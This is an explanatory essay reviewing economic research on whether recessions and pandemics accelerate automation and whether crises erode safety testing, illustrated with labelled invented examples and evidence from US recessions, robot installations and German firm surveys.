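# Do crises speed up automation and weaken safety checks?

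## The two claims and the reasons for and against them

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. One old idea in economics is that organisations automate fastest in bad times. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that recessions encourage the kind of change that later makes an economy grow. A second idea is that the pressure of bad times also leads organisations to test new technology less carefully and to supervise it less once it is running. If both are right, the next recession, pandemic or war would bring in a lot of new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), just when people are checking it least.

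The two claims need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other. A hospital in a pandemic might buy a diagnostic tool in a hurry and still test it properly. A manufacturer in a recession might buy very few machines and also lay off the engineers who inspect them.

A *crisis* here means a sudden shock (a recession, a pandemic, a war or an acute international rivalry) that makes delay more harmful or cuts the money available. A recession mainly cuts money, while a pandemic or a war mainly makes delay more harmful, and governments may spend more freely than usual while it lasts. An argument that holds for one kind of crisis can therefore fail for another.

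### Adoption, invention and job loss

*Automation adoption* means installing and using technology that does tasks people did before, as distinct from inventing it. Arntz, Böhm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* that adoption partly overlaps with research and development (R&D) but mostly follows it, as a technology spreads to companies that had no part in inventing it. The two also respond differently to recessions. Investment in equipment and buildings swings sharply with the economy, while R&D spending dips only mildly in bad times, according to Crouzet and Eberly (2026) in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*. A company can keep up its R&D spending through a recession without automating anything, so figures on R&D budgets can't show whether crises speed up adoption.

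Job losses are also a poor measure of adoption. Economists who study automation pay most attention to *routine occupations*, jobs made up largely of tasks with well-defined procedures. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) divides them into routine-cognitive work, such as clerical, administrative and sales jobs, and routine-manual work, such as production and machine operation. American routine jobs have disappeared mostly during recessions, but a job can disappear because the employer went bankrupt, lost its customers or moved the work abroad. Automation can also happen without layoffs, when it lets the same clerk handle more cases.

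Good evidence for the first claim would compare what organisations installed, and when, with what they would have installed in ordinary times. The basis for comparison can be their pre-crisis plans or similar organisations that the crisis hit less hard. Arntz and colleagues distinguish a crisis "push", in which companies adopt more new technology overall, from a crisis "shift", in which they turn to a different kind, such as tools for working from home. Both can happen at once. If there is a push, many companies should name the crisis as the reason for their main investment, and those investments should noticeably raise the share of new technology in their equipment. A shift supports the claim only if companies shift towards automation.

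### Why a slump could speed adoption

Firms usually have to stop other work to install a machine. American car factories, for example, used to lay off most of their production workers every year at the end of a model's run, then put in new machinery and rearrange the assembly line. The *opportunity cost of adjustment* is the output a firm gives up while it reorganises, and it is smaller when demand is low.

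*The Aggregate Implications of Machine Replacement* (Cooper and Haltiwanger, 1992) models a producer whose machine becomes less productive every period. Replacing the machine reduces output during the replacement (to zero, if the plant has to close), and the new machine starts work only in the following period. The best policy is to replace the machine once its productivity falls below a critical level. A slump raises that level because the lost output is worth less, so the producer scraps machines it would have kept during a boom.

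Suppose, as an invented example, that installing a machine stops a firm's output for four weeks and later saves the firm 300. In a boom, the firm's output is worth 100 a week, so stopping costs 400 and the firm declines. In a slump, output is worth only 50 a week, so stopping costs 200 and the firm installs the same machine. The firm automates when output is worth less than 75 a week, because four weeks of lost output then cost less than the machine saves.

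This argument depends on whether installing the automation interrupts production. *Virtues of Bad Times* (Aghion and Saint-Paul, 1998) compares improvements that reduce a firm's current production with improvements whose cost is unrelated to it. In the paper's model, firms make more of the first kind in slumps and more of the second in booms. A robot line that closes a plant for a month is clearly the first kind. Software that staff can start using immediately is closer to the second, though the hours they spend learning it also reduce output.

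Besides making stoppages cheaper, a crisis could speed up automation by putting companies under pressure to cut costs. Hershbein and Kahn list several theories of how this happens. In one, managers turn their attention from growth to efficiency. In another, a recession changes the costs and benefits of laying people off. In all of them, companies put off reorganising because it is unpleasant, until a large enough shock makes delay worse, so change would come in bursts.

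An economy can also modernise without any existing firm changing its methods. *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari, 2025) models recessions in which the least productive firms close and more productive ones replace them in the recovery. It weighs this gain in productivity against the loss of product variety. The new firms may well use more automation, but higher productivity alone does not show that they do.

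In a pandemic or war, firms also fear that workers will be unavailable because they are ill, under lockdown or in the military. A machine then has some value as insurance on top of the wages it saves, so the 300 in the example goes up. An ordinary recession lowers this insurance value, because unemployment is high and a firm can easily hire the people it needs.

### Why a slump could slow adoption

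A slump that makes it cheaper to stop production usually also makes the new machine less valuable. Suppose the firm in the example has fewer orders for the machine to fill, so the gain from automation falls from 300 to 180. The stoppage still costs 200, so the firm again declines to automate. *Virtue of Bad Times and Financial Market Frictions* gives the general condition: a recession encourages innovation only if it lowers the opportunity cost by more than it lowers the expected return. Cooper and Haltiwanger similarly conclude that a firm should replace its machine when stopping production costs little, but have the new one running in good times. If the cycle were predictable, the best time to replace the machine would be the end of the slump, but managers in a crisis rarely know when it will end.

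A firm that wants to automate also needs money. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow freely raised their R&D in slumps, as the opportunity-cost theory predicts. The tighter a firm's credit, the more its R&D moved with the economy, and in the more constrained firms it fell sharply during recessions. This pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few tangible assets. The findings are about research and apply imperfectly to installing automation. A lender can repossess a robot, so tight credit may hold back robots less than research or software.

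Even cheap credit may not be enough for firms in real danger. *Recessions give businesses time to improve* (LSE Business Review, 2020) described companies that were in "survival mode" during the closures of spring 2020 and could not afford to keep idle staff on for development work. Because layoffs save money at once and a new production system saves it only later, pressure to cut costs can stop the projects it was supposed to speed up.

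Uncertainty is a further reason to delay investment, because a firm cannot easily undo a large installation. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that delay is valuable in such cases because a firm that commits early gives up the chance to learn more first. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernanke wrote that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting.

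The invented firm can illustrate this too. Its output is worth 50 a week, so stopping costs 200, but the gain of 300 from automation is now only an average. Automation will be worth 500 if a large customer renews its contract and 100 if the customer leaves. Both are equally likely, and the firm will know in a month. If it installs now, it ends up either 300 ahead or 100 behind, an average gain of 100. If it waits and installs only on good news, it gains 300 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of 150. Waiting is therefore better unless a month's delay loses the firm more than 50. A crisis creates many uncertainties of this kind at once.

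This reasoning holds only if the news arrives whether or not the firm invests. Crouzet and Eberly contrast buying equipment, where prices and wages become clearer while a company waits, with a drug trial, where nobody learns the result without running the trial. Uncertainty can encourage spending in the second case. A small trial of an AI tool is somewhat like a drug trial, because a company finds out whether the tool works by using it. A crisis might therefore lead to more pilot projects but fewer expensive company-wide installations, in which case the number of pilots would be a misleading measure of adoption.

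Theory alone does not settle which of these forces is stronger, but the older data count against the simple opportunity-cost argument. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Power (1995), in *Machine Replacement and the Business Cycle*, examined American plants from 1972 to 1991 and found that large equipment investments were more frequent when the economy was strong. Two of the three had earlier built the model in which slumps favour replacement. Caballero and Hammour, in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, concluded that recessions, over their whole course, reduce restructuring in an economy. Neither study isolates automation, and a plant that buys fewer machines in a recession might still choose more labour-saving ones. But the claim that crises speed up automation needs an explanation of why automation would behave differently from equipment in general.

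### When less testing is reasonable

The second claim is about *safety diligence*, which means testing a technology before organisations use it, independently reviewing the tests, and monitoring the technology and correcting problems afterwards. Diligence takes time. The *cost of delay* is the benefit that people lose for each day or week that testing holds back a useful technology. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy described the dilemma for drugs and vaccines during COVID-19: too little testing can release a useless or harmful product, and too much can lead to deaths through delay.

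A second invented example, again only an illustration, puts numbers on the trade-off. Let the total cost of testing for *T* weeks be

*bT* + *pH*·exp(−*T*/τ)

The first term is the cost of delay, at *b* a week. The second is the expected harm from a defect that testing misses. Here *p* is the chance that the product has a hidden defect, *H* is the harm the defect would do, and exp(−*T*/τ) is the chance that *T* weeks of testing fail to find it. The constant τ measures how slowly testing finds defects: after τ weeks, a defect still has a 37% chance of being hidden. Another week of testing always costs *b*, but it prevents less harm than the week before, because the easy discoveries come first. The total is lowest where the two balance:

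*T* = τ·ln(*pH*/(τ*b*))

If that number is negative, the best *T* is zero.

Software engineers have known a rule of this form since about 1980, when Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto worked out when to stop testing a program and release it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing using Fault Tolerance*, restate it and count the cost of missing a delivery date as part of the cost of testing. They note that if delay is costly enough, the best policy is not to test at all.

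With *p* = 0.1 and τ = 4, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | Weekly cost of delay (*b*) | Harm (*H*) | Best testing time | Chance of releasing a defect | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 5 | 1,000 | 6.4 weeks | 2% | 52 |
| Crisis in which delay costs more | 20 | 1,000 | 0.9 weeks | 8% | 98 |
| Same crisis, with four times the exposure | 20 | 4,000 | 6.4 weeks | 2% | 209 |

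When each week of delay causes four times as much loss, the best testing time falls from 6.4 weeks to 0.9. The shorter test makes the release of a defective product four times as likely, but it is still the better choice because the total loss is 98, compared with 149 if the regulator keeps to the usual 6.4 weeks. If each week of delay caused a loss of 25 or more, the best testing time would be zero. The American drug regulator came fairly close to that in March 2020, when it let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests based on their own checks.

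But crises often expose far more people than usual to a product. If that exposure quadruples the possible harm, the best testing time goes back to 6.4 weeks. Someone who considered only the harm from delay and tested for 0.9 weeks would face a total harm of 338 instead of 209.

*Erosion of diligence* is a cut in checks that is larger than the cost of delay justifies or that outlasts the emergency. Shorter testing alone does not count. In the example, the cut to 0.9 weeks is reasonable if only the cost of delay has risen, but it is erosion if exposure has also quadrupled. It also becomes erosion if the 0.9-week rule stays in force after the emergency, when *b* is back at 5 and *H* at 1,000, because the total cost is then 84 instead of the 52 from a normal test.

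The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes will set *H* at 250 and choose 0.9 weeks even in normal times. For a company near bankruptcy, every week without sales may threaten its survival, which raises *b* for the company but not for the public. Either company could correctly calculate what is best for itself and still erode diligence.

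Organisations have some ways to make a short test safer. *Emergency authorisation* is permission to use a product during an emergency on less evidence than normal approval requires. *Monitoring after release* is the collection of evidence on harm and performance once a product is in use, with the power to withdraw it. Emergency authorisation makes much more sense when combined with monitoring. If monitoring catches a defect after it has done a quarter of its damage, *H* falls from 4,000 to 1,000 and a test of 0.9 weeks is reasonable again. Monitoring does not help with harm that happens all at once or that nobody notices. Adding testers also helps. If they halve τ to 2 in the crisis where only the cost of delay rises, the best testing time rises to 1.8 weeks and the total cost, excluding their pay, falls from 98 to 77.

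In a crisis, though, nobody knows *p* or *H* with much confidence, and early estimates can mislead. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, applied the software rule using only the failures found so far, as a manager would have to. They used data from one project with 397 recorded faults and assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 after it. Following the rule at the first opportunity would have meant releasing after 30,500 units of testing time, which would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best possible moment. Waiting until the rule had given the same answer at 42 checks in a row cut the excess to 0.3%. One dataset is thin support for a general lesson, but it shows how a sensible rule can lead to early release when there are few data.

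A harmful failure is therefore weak evidence for the second claim, since some defects get through even the best testing schedule, and a short test is weak evidence too. A convincing case needs evidence of what the usual checks were, which ones the organisation dropped, what harm waiting would have done and to whom, and whether the checks came back afterwards. It also needs evidence from the years before the crisis, because the crisis cannot explain poor testing that began before it.

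## American recessions from 1990 to 2009

The United States had three recessions between 1990 and 2009: a short one in 1990–91, another in 2001, and the Great Recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. Most of the routine jobs the country lost over almost three decades disappeared around those recessions, and some economists take this as a sign that firms automate during recessions. Job advertisements and computer purchases are better evidence of automation than job losses, though they have gaps too.

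### When the routine jobs disappeared

*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012, updated 2018) classes American clerical, sales and blue-collar jobs as routine. It classes managers, doctors and programmers as non-routine, along with janitors, bartenders and home care aides, because their work requires flexibility or dealing with people. Routine jobs mostly pay middling wages, so their decline moves employment towards the top and bottom of the pay scale, which economists call job polarisation.

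Jaimovich and Siu tracked monthly employment per adult from July 1967 to December 2017. Routine employment per adult was fairly steady until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017, while non-routine employment kept growing. They found that 88% of the fall came within three windows, each running from six months before a recession began to six months after it ended. Together, those windows cover only about a fifth of the time between 1990 and 2017.

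Routine employment per head fell more with each recession. It fell by 3.5% up to the end of the 1990–91 recession and by another 1.8% in the two years afterwards. It fell by 6.2% in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession. It fell by 11.8% in the Great Recession and by a further 3.9% by the end of 2017. Between recessions it was roughly flat.

Routine workers had also suffered nearly all the job losses in the recessions of 1970 to 1982, but those jobs came back. The table gives Jaimovich and Siu's figures, with each recession listed by the year it ended.

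| Recession | Routine occupations' share of all job losses | Months from the end of the recession until total employment stopped falling |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | 6 |
| 1975 | 97% | 4 |
| 1982 | 145% | 2 |
| 1991 | 89% | 17 |
| 2001 | 91% | 23 |
| 2009 | 94% | 23 |

The 1982 figure is above 100% because employment in other occupations grew. Output recovered at a similar speed in both periods, taking an average of seven months to regain half its losses after the earlier recessions and nine months after the later ones. Economists call the later episodes *jobless recoveries*.

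Jaimovich and Siu recalculated the three later recoveries as if routine employment had recovered the way it did in the earlier ones. Total employment would then have started growing five months after the 1991 and 2001 recessions and seven months after the 2009 one. This calculation shows that the missing routine jobs were numerous enough to account for the jobless recoveries, but not why employers did without them.

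### Why the timing is weak evidence of automation

Steady automation can produce this pattern of sudden drops. Suppose an economy has 100 routine jobs and machines replace one every year, in good times and bad. A one-year recession destroys another nine through lost sales, and rising demand then brings back one job a year for nine years. Routine employment falls by ten in the recession and stays flat for the next nine years. All the net job losses happen in the recession, but only a tenth of the automation does. The recovery is jobless because automation removes one job for each one that returns.

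The recessions before 1990 make this explanation more plausible, because routine jobs already accounted for almost all the losses before their long decline began. In *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan (2015) found that middle-skill jobs have traditionally risen and fallen with the economy more than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. They also found that these workers are the most likely to leave the labour force after losing their jobs, which could hold employment down after a recession even where machines had replaced no one.

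Jaimovich and Siu found that manufacturing accounts for only 37% of the routine jobs lost since 1990 and construction for 6%, and that the sudden drops remain when construction occupations are left out. High-school graduates in non-routine jobs had only mild losses in the three later recessions, so education alone doesn't explain the pattern. These findings make it harder to attribute the losses to a few volatile industries, but they don't show what replaced the workers.

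Some of the work may have gone to cheaper labour abroad. Hershbein and Kahn treat that move and the adoption of new machines as parts of the same shift.

### Recoveries in other countries

If technology caused the jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, since they were also losing middle-skill jobs to machines. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries in each country. They compared recoveries before and after 1985 to see whether industries that rely heavily on routine work had started to recover more slowly than others.

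In the United States, industries with more routine work had started to recover more slowly from recessions. For an industry one standard deviation more routine than average, growth in hours worked during the first year of a recovery worsened by about two percentage points relative to the average industry. Across all 17 countries, the worsening was only about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Industries whose work robots could do had not started to recover more slowly either, and neither had middle-skill employment.

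Graetz and Michaels concluded that technology was probably not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. That leaves two explanations for the American ones. American firms may use technology differently, or American policies and institutions may have changed how firms and workers behave after a recession. Graetz and Michaels mention longer unemployment benefits and the decline of unions as possibilities.

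In their 2018 update, Jaimovich and Siu replied with their own figures for 14 European countries. Before 1990, employment in the year after a recession grew on average by 1.44 times the amount lost. After 1990 it fell further, by an average of 0.73 times the amount lost, while the recovery in output hardly changed. They argued that a recovery has to be measured against the loss, since 1% growth means something different after a 1% fall than after a 5% fall. However, the ratio can be very large when few jobs were lost, and the European results before 1990 vary widely. Jaimovich and Siu also lacked comparable data on occupations in those countries, so they could not show that routine jobs were responsible. They accepted that the link between routine jobs and jobless recoveries worldwide needs more study.

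Graetz and Michaels's result counts against treating American job losses as a general effect of technology. It is less informative about adoption, because their robot measure estimates how much of an industry's work robots could do, based on American occupations in 1980, not how many robots firms installed.

### Job advertisements in hard-hit cities

Hershbein and Kahn looked for changes in how firms worked as well as in how many people they employed. They reasoned that a firm with new office technology would want people who could use it, so it should start to require more skills in its job advertisements.

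Their data consisted of nearly 100 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 metropolitan areas. Burning Glass Technologies had collected the advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. For each one, they recorded whether the employer asked for education, experience, computer skills or "cognitive" skills, which they identified from words such as "research", "solving" and "statistic".

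The share of job advertisements across the country that asked for some level of education rose from about 34% in 2007 to 57% in 2010–2015. The increase may partly reflect changes in which employers were advertising online, so Hershbein and Kahn compared cities that the recession hit hard with cities that it hit less.

They ranked cities by how much employment growth each would be expected to lose, given its mix of industries in 2004–2005 and how those industries fared nationally. They did not use actual job losses because those also depend on things like migration. They then compared a city at the 90th percentile of severity with one at the 10th. Employment and unemployment had followed similar paths in the two kinds of city before the recession, which makes the comparison more credible.

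By 2010 the share of advertisements with an education requirement had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit city than in the other. The gap was 5.0 points for experience and about 2 points each for cognitive and computer skills. Within the same occupation, the gaps for cognitive and computer skills were between 2 and 3 points. In 2015 about three-quarters of the education gap and 85% of the experience gap remained, although unemployment rates had converged.

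Detroit and Pittsburgh illustrate the result. In 2007, about a third of job advertisements in each city listed an education requirement. By 2010, that share had risen nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit, which was hit harder, than in Pittsburgh. Detroit's requirements were still high in 2015.

Higher requirements are only indirect evidence of new technology, so Hershbein and Kahn also used a survey by the market research firm Harte-Hanks that counts personal computers at business sites. Between 2006 and 2012, sites in hard-hit cities added about 1.5 more computers per pre-recession employee than sites in less-hit cities. That gap is larger than the average increase across all cities, which was 0.93, but Hershbein and Kahn explain that a few extreme values inflate it. When they removed those values, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant from 2008 to 2012. By 2014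 it had narrowed and was no longer significant.

Firms that invested more also tended to raise their skill requirements more. In hard-hit cities, skill requirements rose about 30% to 50% more at firms that had greatly increased their number of computers than at firms that had not. Hershbein and Kahn found a similar pattern when they measured investment by the value of listed firms' property, plant and equipment.

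The effects on workers differed between factories and offices. In 2009 the extra risk of layoff in hard-hit cities was nearly three times as high for routine manual workers as for other workers. Their share of local employment fell by about two percentage points more than in less-hit cities and had regained only half of that by 2015. The share of routine office and sales jobs did not fall in the same way. Employers in hard-hit cities asked more of these workers, and by 2015 their wages had grown about 0.5% faster than those in other occupations. Hershbein and Kahn suggest that machines replaced some factory workers, while software changed what office workers did. A salesperson might now analyse customer data but still have to close the sale. If that is right, a recession can speed up automation in offices without shrinking the affected occupations.

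The computer figures do not fully support this conclusion, however. The number of computers in an office does not show which tasks they took over, and the figures for a firm's property also include buildings and vans. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary from Hershbein's employer, calls the study the first direct evidence that the Great Recession led firms to adopt new technology. "Direct" is too strong, because the result is inferred from job requirements and computer counts.

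Another problem is that the advertisements from 2008 and 2009 are missing. Hershbein and Kahn consider the gap unimportant for their purpose, because hiring had collapsed in those years and they were interested in lasting changes. The gap matters more for the claim about crises, because the remaining advertisements cannot show whether firms reorganised when the recession was at its worst or waited until business was improving. The opportunity-cost argument would be much weaker if they waited.

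### Were employers just being choosy?

Employers might also have raised their requirements because high unemployment let them demand a degree for jobs that had never needed one. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance argued for this explanation in two papers in 2016. Using a version of the same data, they found that requirements rose in hard-hit counties after the recession and fell as labour markets improved.

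Hershbein and Kahn disagreed, arguing that the apparent decline depends heavily on 2012, when the education gap between hard-hit and less-hit cities shrank temporarily before widening again. In an online appendix, they reported that between 2007 and 2012 the share of advertisements that did not name the employer fell by 6.6 points more in hard-hit cities than in less-hit ones. No other year showed a similar difference, so the 2012 dip may be partly a quirk of the data.

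Their results also hardly changed when they allowed for local differences in unemployment, employment and quitting among workers with different levels of education. On average, 60% to 70% of the increase in a firm's standards between 2007 and 2010 was still there in 2015. Employers also bought more computers at the same time, which they would have had no obvious reason to do if they had only been taking advantage of a crowded market.

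The rival explanation accounts least well for the link with investment. The persistence of higher requirements is less convincing evidence against it, because a company that added a degree requirement in 2010 might have reused the same advertisement for years. The hard-hit cities had also not fully recovered by 2015. Relative to less-hit cities, their employment rate among people with no more than a high-school diploma was still about one percentage point lower than before the recession. Hershbein and Kahn think new technology may have made those workers' skills obsolete, but the same figure could mean that employers still had plenty of applicants.

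Both explanations are probably partly right. In routine manual jobs, the extra education and experience requirements appeared in 2010 and faded within a few years, which fits employers being temporarily choosy. In routine office jobs, most of the increases lasted, which better fits a change in the work.

### Did the country as a whole automate faster?

Even if new technology explains the whole gap between cities, the recession may not have sped up adoption nationally. Hershbein and Kahn's method removes changes common to all cities in a given year and measures only the differences between cities. Suppose, as another invented example, that two cities would each have bought 100 machines in normal times, and the recession cuts purchases to 60 in the less-hit city and 70 in the hard-hit one. Comparing them would show ten extra machines where the recession was worse, although both cities bought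 fewer than they would have without it.

Firms worldwide installed about 113,000 industrial robots in 2008, about 60,000 in 2009 and about 120,000 in 2010, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The recession made it less costly to stop production and install robots, but car makers, the largest buyers, were short of both customers and money. Some of the robots installed in 2010 were probably purchases that firms had put off in 2009.

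Robots are a narrow measure of automation. Factories use most of them, whereas Hershbein and Kahn found the clearest rise in skill requirements in office jobs. But information technology also appears to follow the usual cycle. Graetz and Michaels found that its use, like that of other capital, grows faster in booms and more slowly in slumps. This pattern was as strong after 1985 as before, both in the United States alone and across all 17 countries. Lopez-Garcia (2024), in *Discussion of the paper "Do recessions slow technology growth?"*, reviewed research for the European Central Bank which found that weak demand can also affect spending on new technology at firms that have no trouble borrowing.

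Hershbein and Kahn acknowledge that investment usually falls in recessions, but suggest that the change may differ greatly between places and firms. This is reasonable, because a recession could reduce automation overall and still push the firms under most pressure to automate sooner than other firms. Their evidence supports this narrower claim fairly well, but it does not show that American firms as a group installed more technology than they would have without the Great Recession.

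### How much sooner?

Economists can estimate what would have happened without the recession by simulating the economy without it. *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) models an economy that is gradually moving to a technology that needs more skilled workers. The model assumes that adjustment has a lower opportunity cost in a recession, so firms prefer to adopt the technology then. Workers also choose recessions to learn new skills, because they give up less by taking time away from work.

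Both decisions take people and resources out of current production, which deepens the recession, but they also move the economy to the new technology faster. When Kopytov and colleagues fitted the model to American data, it reproduced both the long decline in routine employment and its sudden drop in the Great Recession.

The model assumes from the start that adoption disrupts production, so its good fit is not independent proof that firms behave this way. Steady automation combined with ordinary layoffs can also produce a long decline with sudden drops, as the example of the 100 routine jobs showed. The model is more useful for judging how large the effect would be if the opportunity-cost argument were correct.

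According to Kopytov and colleagues, the share of routine jobs in employment would still have reached its observed level by 2012 without the Great Recession, so the recession brought the change forward by a few years at most. The computer survey fits an effect of about that length, because the gap between hard-hit and less-hit cities had begun to narrow by 2014. Hershbein and Kahn suggest that firms in the less-hit cities may have been starting to catch up.

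## Automation during COVID-19

COVID-19 gave firms reasons to automate that an ordinary recession does not. Workers fell ill or had to stay at home, while machines could keep running. Governments also lent or gave firms a lot of money, so tight credit was less of an obstacle than in the Great Recession. Many executives and economists expected a wave of automation. The best evidence on what firms installed comes from Germany, where investment in advanced technology fell by nearly half in offices and by much more in factories. China is the main exception, but firms there may have been responding to a shortage of workers that most crises do not cause.

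### What people expected in 2020

In 2020 the World Economic Forum surveyed business leaders and personnel strategists at large companies around the world. *Pandemics and Automation* (Saadi Sedik and Yoo, 2021) reports that more than 80% of them were speeding up the digitalisation of work and expanding remote work, and that 50% said they would speed up the automation of jobs. These were statements of intent, and large companies are not typical of all employers.

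A model published by Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu in 2020 gave some theoretical support to the idea that the pandemic would speed up automation. In the model, a pandemic reduces demand, which discourages investment, but also makes firms uncertain about how productive their workers will be. On balance, firms automate more because they expect further disruptions to their workforce. Firms in 2020 were uncertain about customers as well as workers, and uncertainty about customers is a reason to delay investment, as in Bernanke's argument.

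The Pennsylvania Turnpike was an early case. It stopped taking cash because of the virus, and in June 2020 it decided to lay off 500 toll collectors permanently. In *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?*, Ding and Saenz Molina (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used the government's monthly employment survey to look for signs of similar automation across the American economy. They called an occupation automatable if Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated, in a well-known study, at least a 70% chance that existing technology could take it over. In January 2020, about 61 million American jobs were in automatable occupations, including those of cashiers, receptionists and waiters, and about 91 million were not.

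By April 2020, automatable occupations had lost 21.9 of every 100 jobs, compared with 10.6 in other occupations. Many people soon went back to work, and by August the gap had narrowed from 11.3 jobs per 100 to 4.2, or about 2.6 million jobs.

Lockdowns would have caused some of this gap even without any automation. About 77% of automatable jobs required people to be at the workplace, compared with 50% of other jobs. Ding and Saenz Molina therefore compared automatable jobs with other jobs that were equally possible to do from home. Among jobs that people could not do from home, losses by August were still 5.7 per 100 higher for the automatable ones. There was no such gap among jobs that people could do from home. This pattern could have arisen because firms replaced staff who had to come in with machines, or because restaurants and shops lost their customers.

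Ding and Saenz Molina answered the question in their title with "a tentative yes", but acknowledged that they could not observe whether machines had replaced anyone. The gap was also much smaller when they compared routine jobs with non-routine ones, the division used in research on American recessions. The pandemic had hit many service jobs, such as waiting tables, that do not follow a fixed procedure.

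### Robots after earlier epidemics

Saadi Sedik and Yoo, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looked at machines instead of jobs. They collected figures on robot installations in 18 industries in 40 countries and examined what happened after four earlier epidemics: SARS in 2003, the H1N1 influenza in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. In simplified form, they estimated

*R* = β*D* + controls

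*R* is the number of robots per 1,000 employees that an industry installed in the years after a given date. *D* is 1 if an epidemic reached the country in the starting year and 0 otherwise. The controls account for lasting differences between countries and industries, earlier robot purchases and world economic growth. With these controls, β is the number of extra robots per 1,000 employees that followed an epidemic. Saadi Sedik and Yoo estimated β separately for each year up to four years afterwards.

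Industries installed an estimated 0.35 extra robots per 1,000 employees within two years of an epidemic and 0.7 within four. The four-year increase was about 20% over what they would have installed without an epidemic. This estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.25 robots per 1,000 employees. The average industry in the sample installed about 0.8 robots per 1,000 employees each year, so the central estimate equals a little less than one additional year of purchases.

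The main weakness of Saadi Sedik and Yoo's study is the timing of the 2009 influenza, which reached 37 of the 40 countries during the financial crisis. Robot purchases collapsed that year and then recovered strongly, so the recovery could be mistaken for an effect of influenza. Researchers usually deal with this problem by adjusting for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Saadi Sedik and Yoo couldn't do so, because almost every country had influenza at once and the adjustment would have removed its effect too. They adjusted only for differences between five-year periods.

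Without the 2009 influenza, the estimate stayed about the same size but became less precise, because more than half of the epidemic episodes were gone. The remaining episodes are not very convincing tests either. The study counts six western European countries as affected by SARS, and Britain, Italy, Spain and the United States as affected by Ebola, but each had only a handful of patients. A few cases of Ebola seem unlikely to have led Italian factories to buy robots, so the similar estimate without influenza may reflect something other than the epidemics.

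Saadi Sedik and Yoo also found that robot installations rose more after severe epidemics, whether they measured severity by cases, deaths or weak economic growth. The results for cases and deaths provide some evidence that disease mattered, since influenza did not necessarily spread most in the countries with the worst financial problems. The result for weak growth is weaker evidence, because a rebound from the financial crisis would also be largest where the slump had been deepest.

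### What German firms installed

Arntz and colleagues asked firms directly what they had bought, when and why. Between October 2021 and July 2022, interviewers telephoned managers at 3,003 German workplaces, chosen to represent employers of all sizes in the private and public sectors.

The survey was about "frontier" technology, meaning equipment that largely controls itself and is fully connected to a firm's central computer system. Examples include cloud computing and automated marketing in offices, and robots with advanced sensors and software that coordinates machines in real time in factories. Artificial intelligence was part of 26% of the office investments and 11% of the production investments. Personal computers and ordinary industrial robots belonged to an older category, so the main results leave out much conventional automation.

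Managers named their most important frontier investment since 2016 and said whether they had made it before or after the pandemic began. If it came after, the interviewer asked whether the pandemic was the reason. Arntz and colleagues also included questions about smaller investments, to catch as many pandemic-related purchases as possible.

The share of firms making their main investment in office technology fell from just over 6% a year in the three and a half years before the pandemic (22.3% in total) to 3.6% a year in its first two years or so (7.6% in total). Only about half of the 7.6% gave the pandemic as their reason. Main investments in production technology fell from 3% of firms a year to 0.5%, and almost no firm made one because of the pandemic.

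These rates count one investment per firm, so they leave out a firm's 2020 purchase if it had made a larger one in 2018. With smaller purchases included, 10.1% of firms had invested in office technology because of the pandemic. These investments raised the frontier share of a firm's office equipment by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for investments before the pandemic. The 5-point estimate is probably too high, because these firms were already planning in 2016 to adopt more new technology than other firms.

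Arntz and colleagues then estimated how much investment Germany had lost. Before the pandemic, new investments raised the average frontier share by about 0.9 points a year. At that pace they would have added 1.9 points during the pandemic, but they added only 0.6. The shortfall of 1.3 points equals 1.4 years of investment at the pre-pandemic pace.

This calculation assumes that the earlier pace would have continued. To check it, Arntz and colleagues used a 2016 survey in which several hundred of the same workplaces had reported their plans for the next five years. Compared with those plans, the shortfall was slightly larger, at about 1.5 points. The agreement is reassuring because firms had written down their plans long before the pandemic, so the result does not depend on managers correctly remembering when they bought something.

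It is less certain that the pandemic alone caused the decline. Most of the interviews took place in 2022, when German firms also faced parts shortages and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Firms that the pandemic hit harder, for example through closures or lost sales, did not cut investment more than others. Arntz and colleagues think this is because uncertainty and weak demand affected the whole economy. That may well be right, but it leaves no unaffected firms for comparison.

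Slight evidence suggests that the opportunity-cost argument held for some firms. Firms that invested during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to it had more employees on short-time work, a scheme in which the government pays part of the wages of staff who have too little to do. These firms may have used the quiet period to install new systems, but there were too few of them to offset the general decline.

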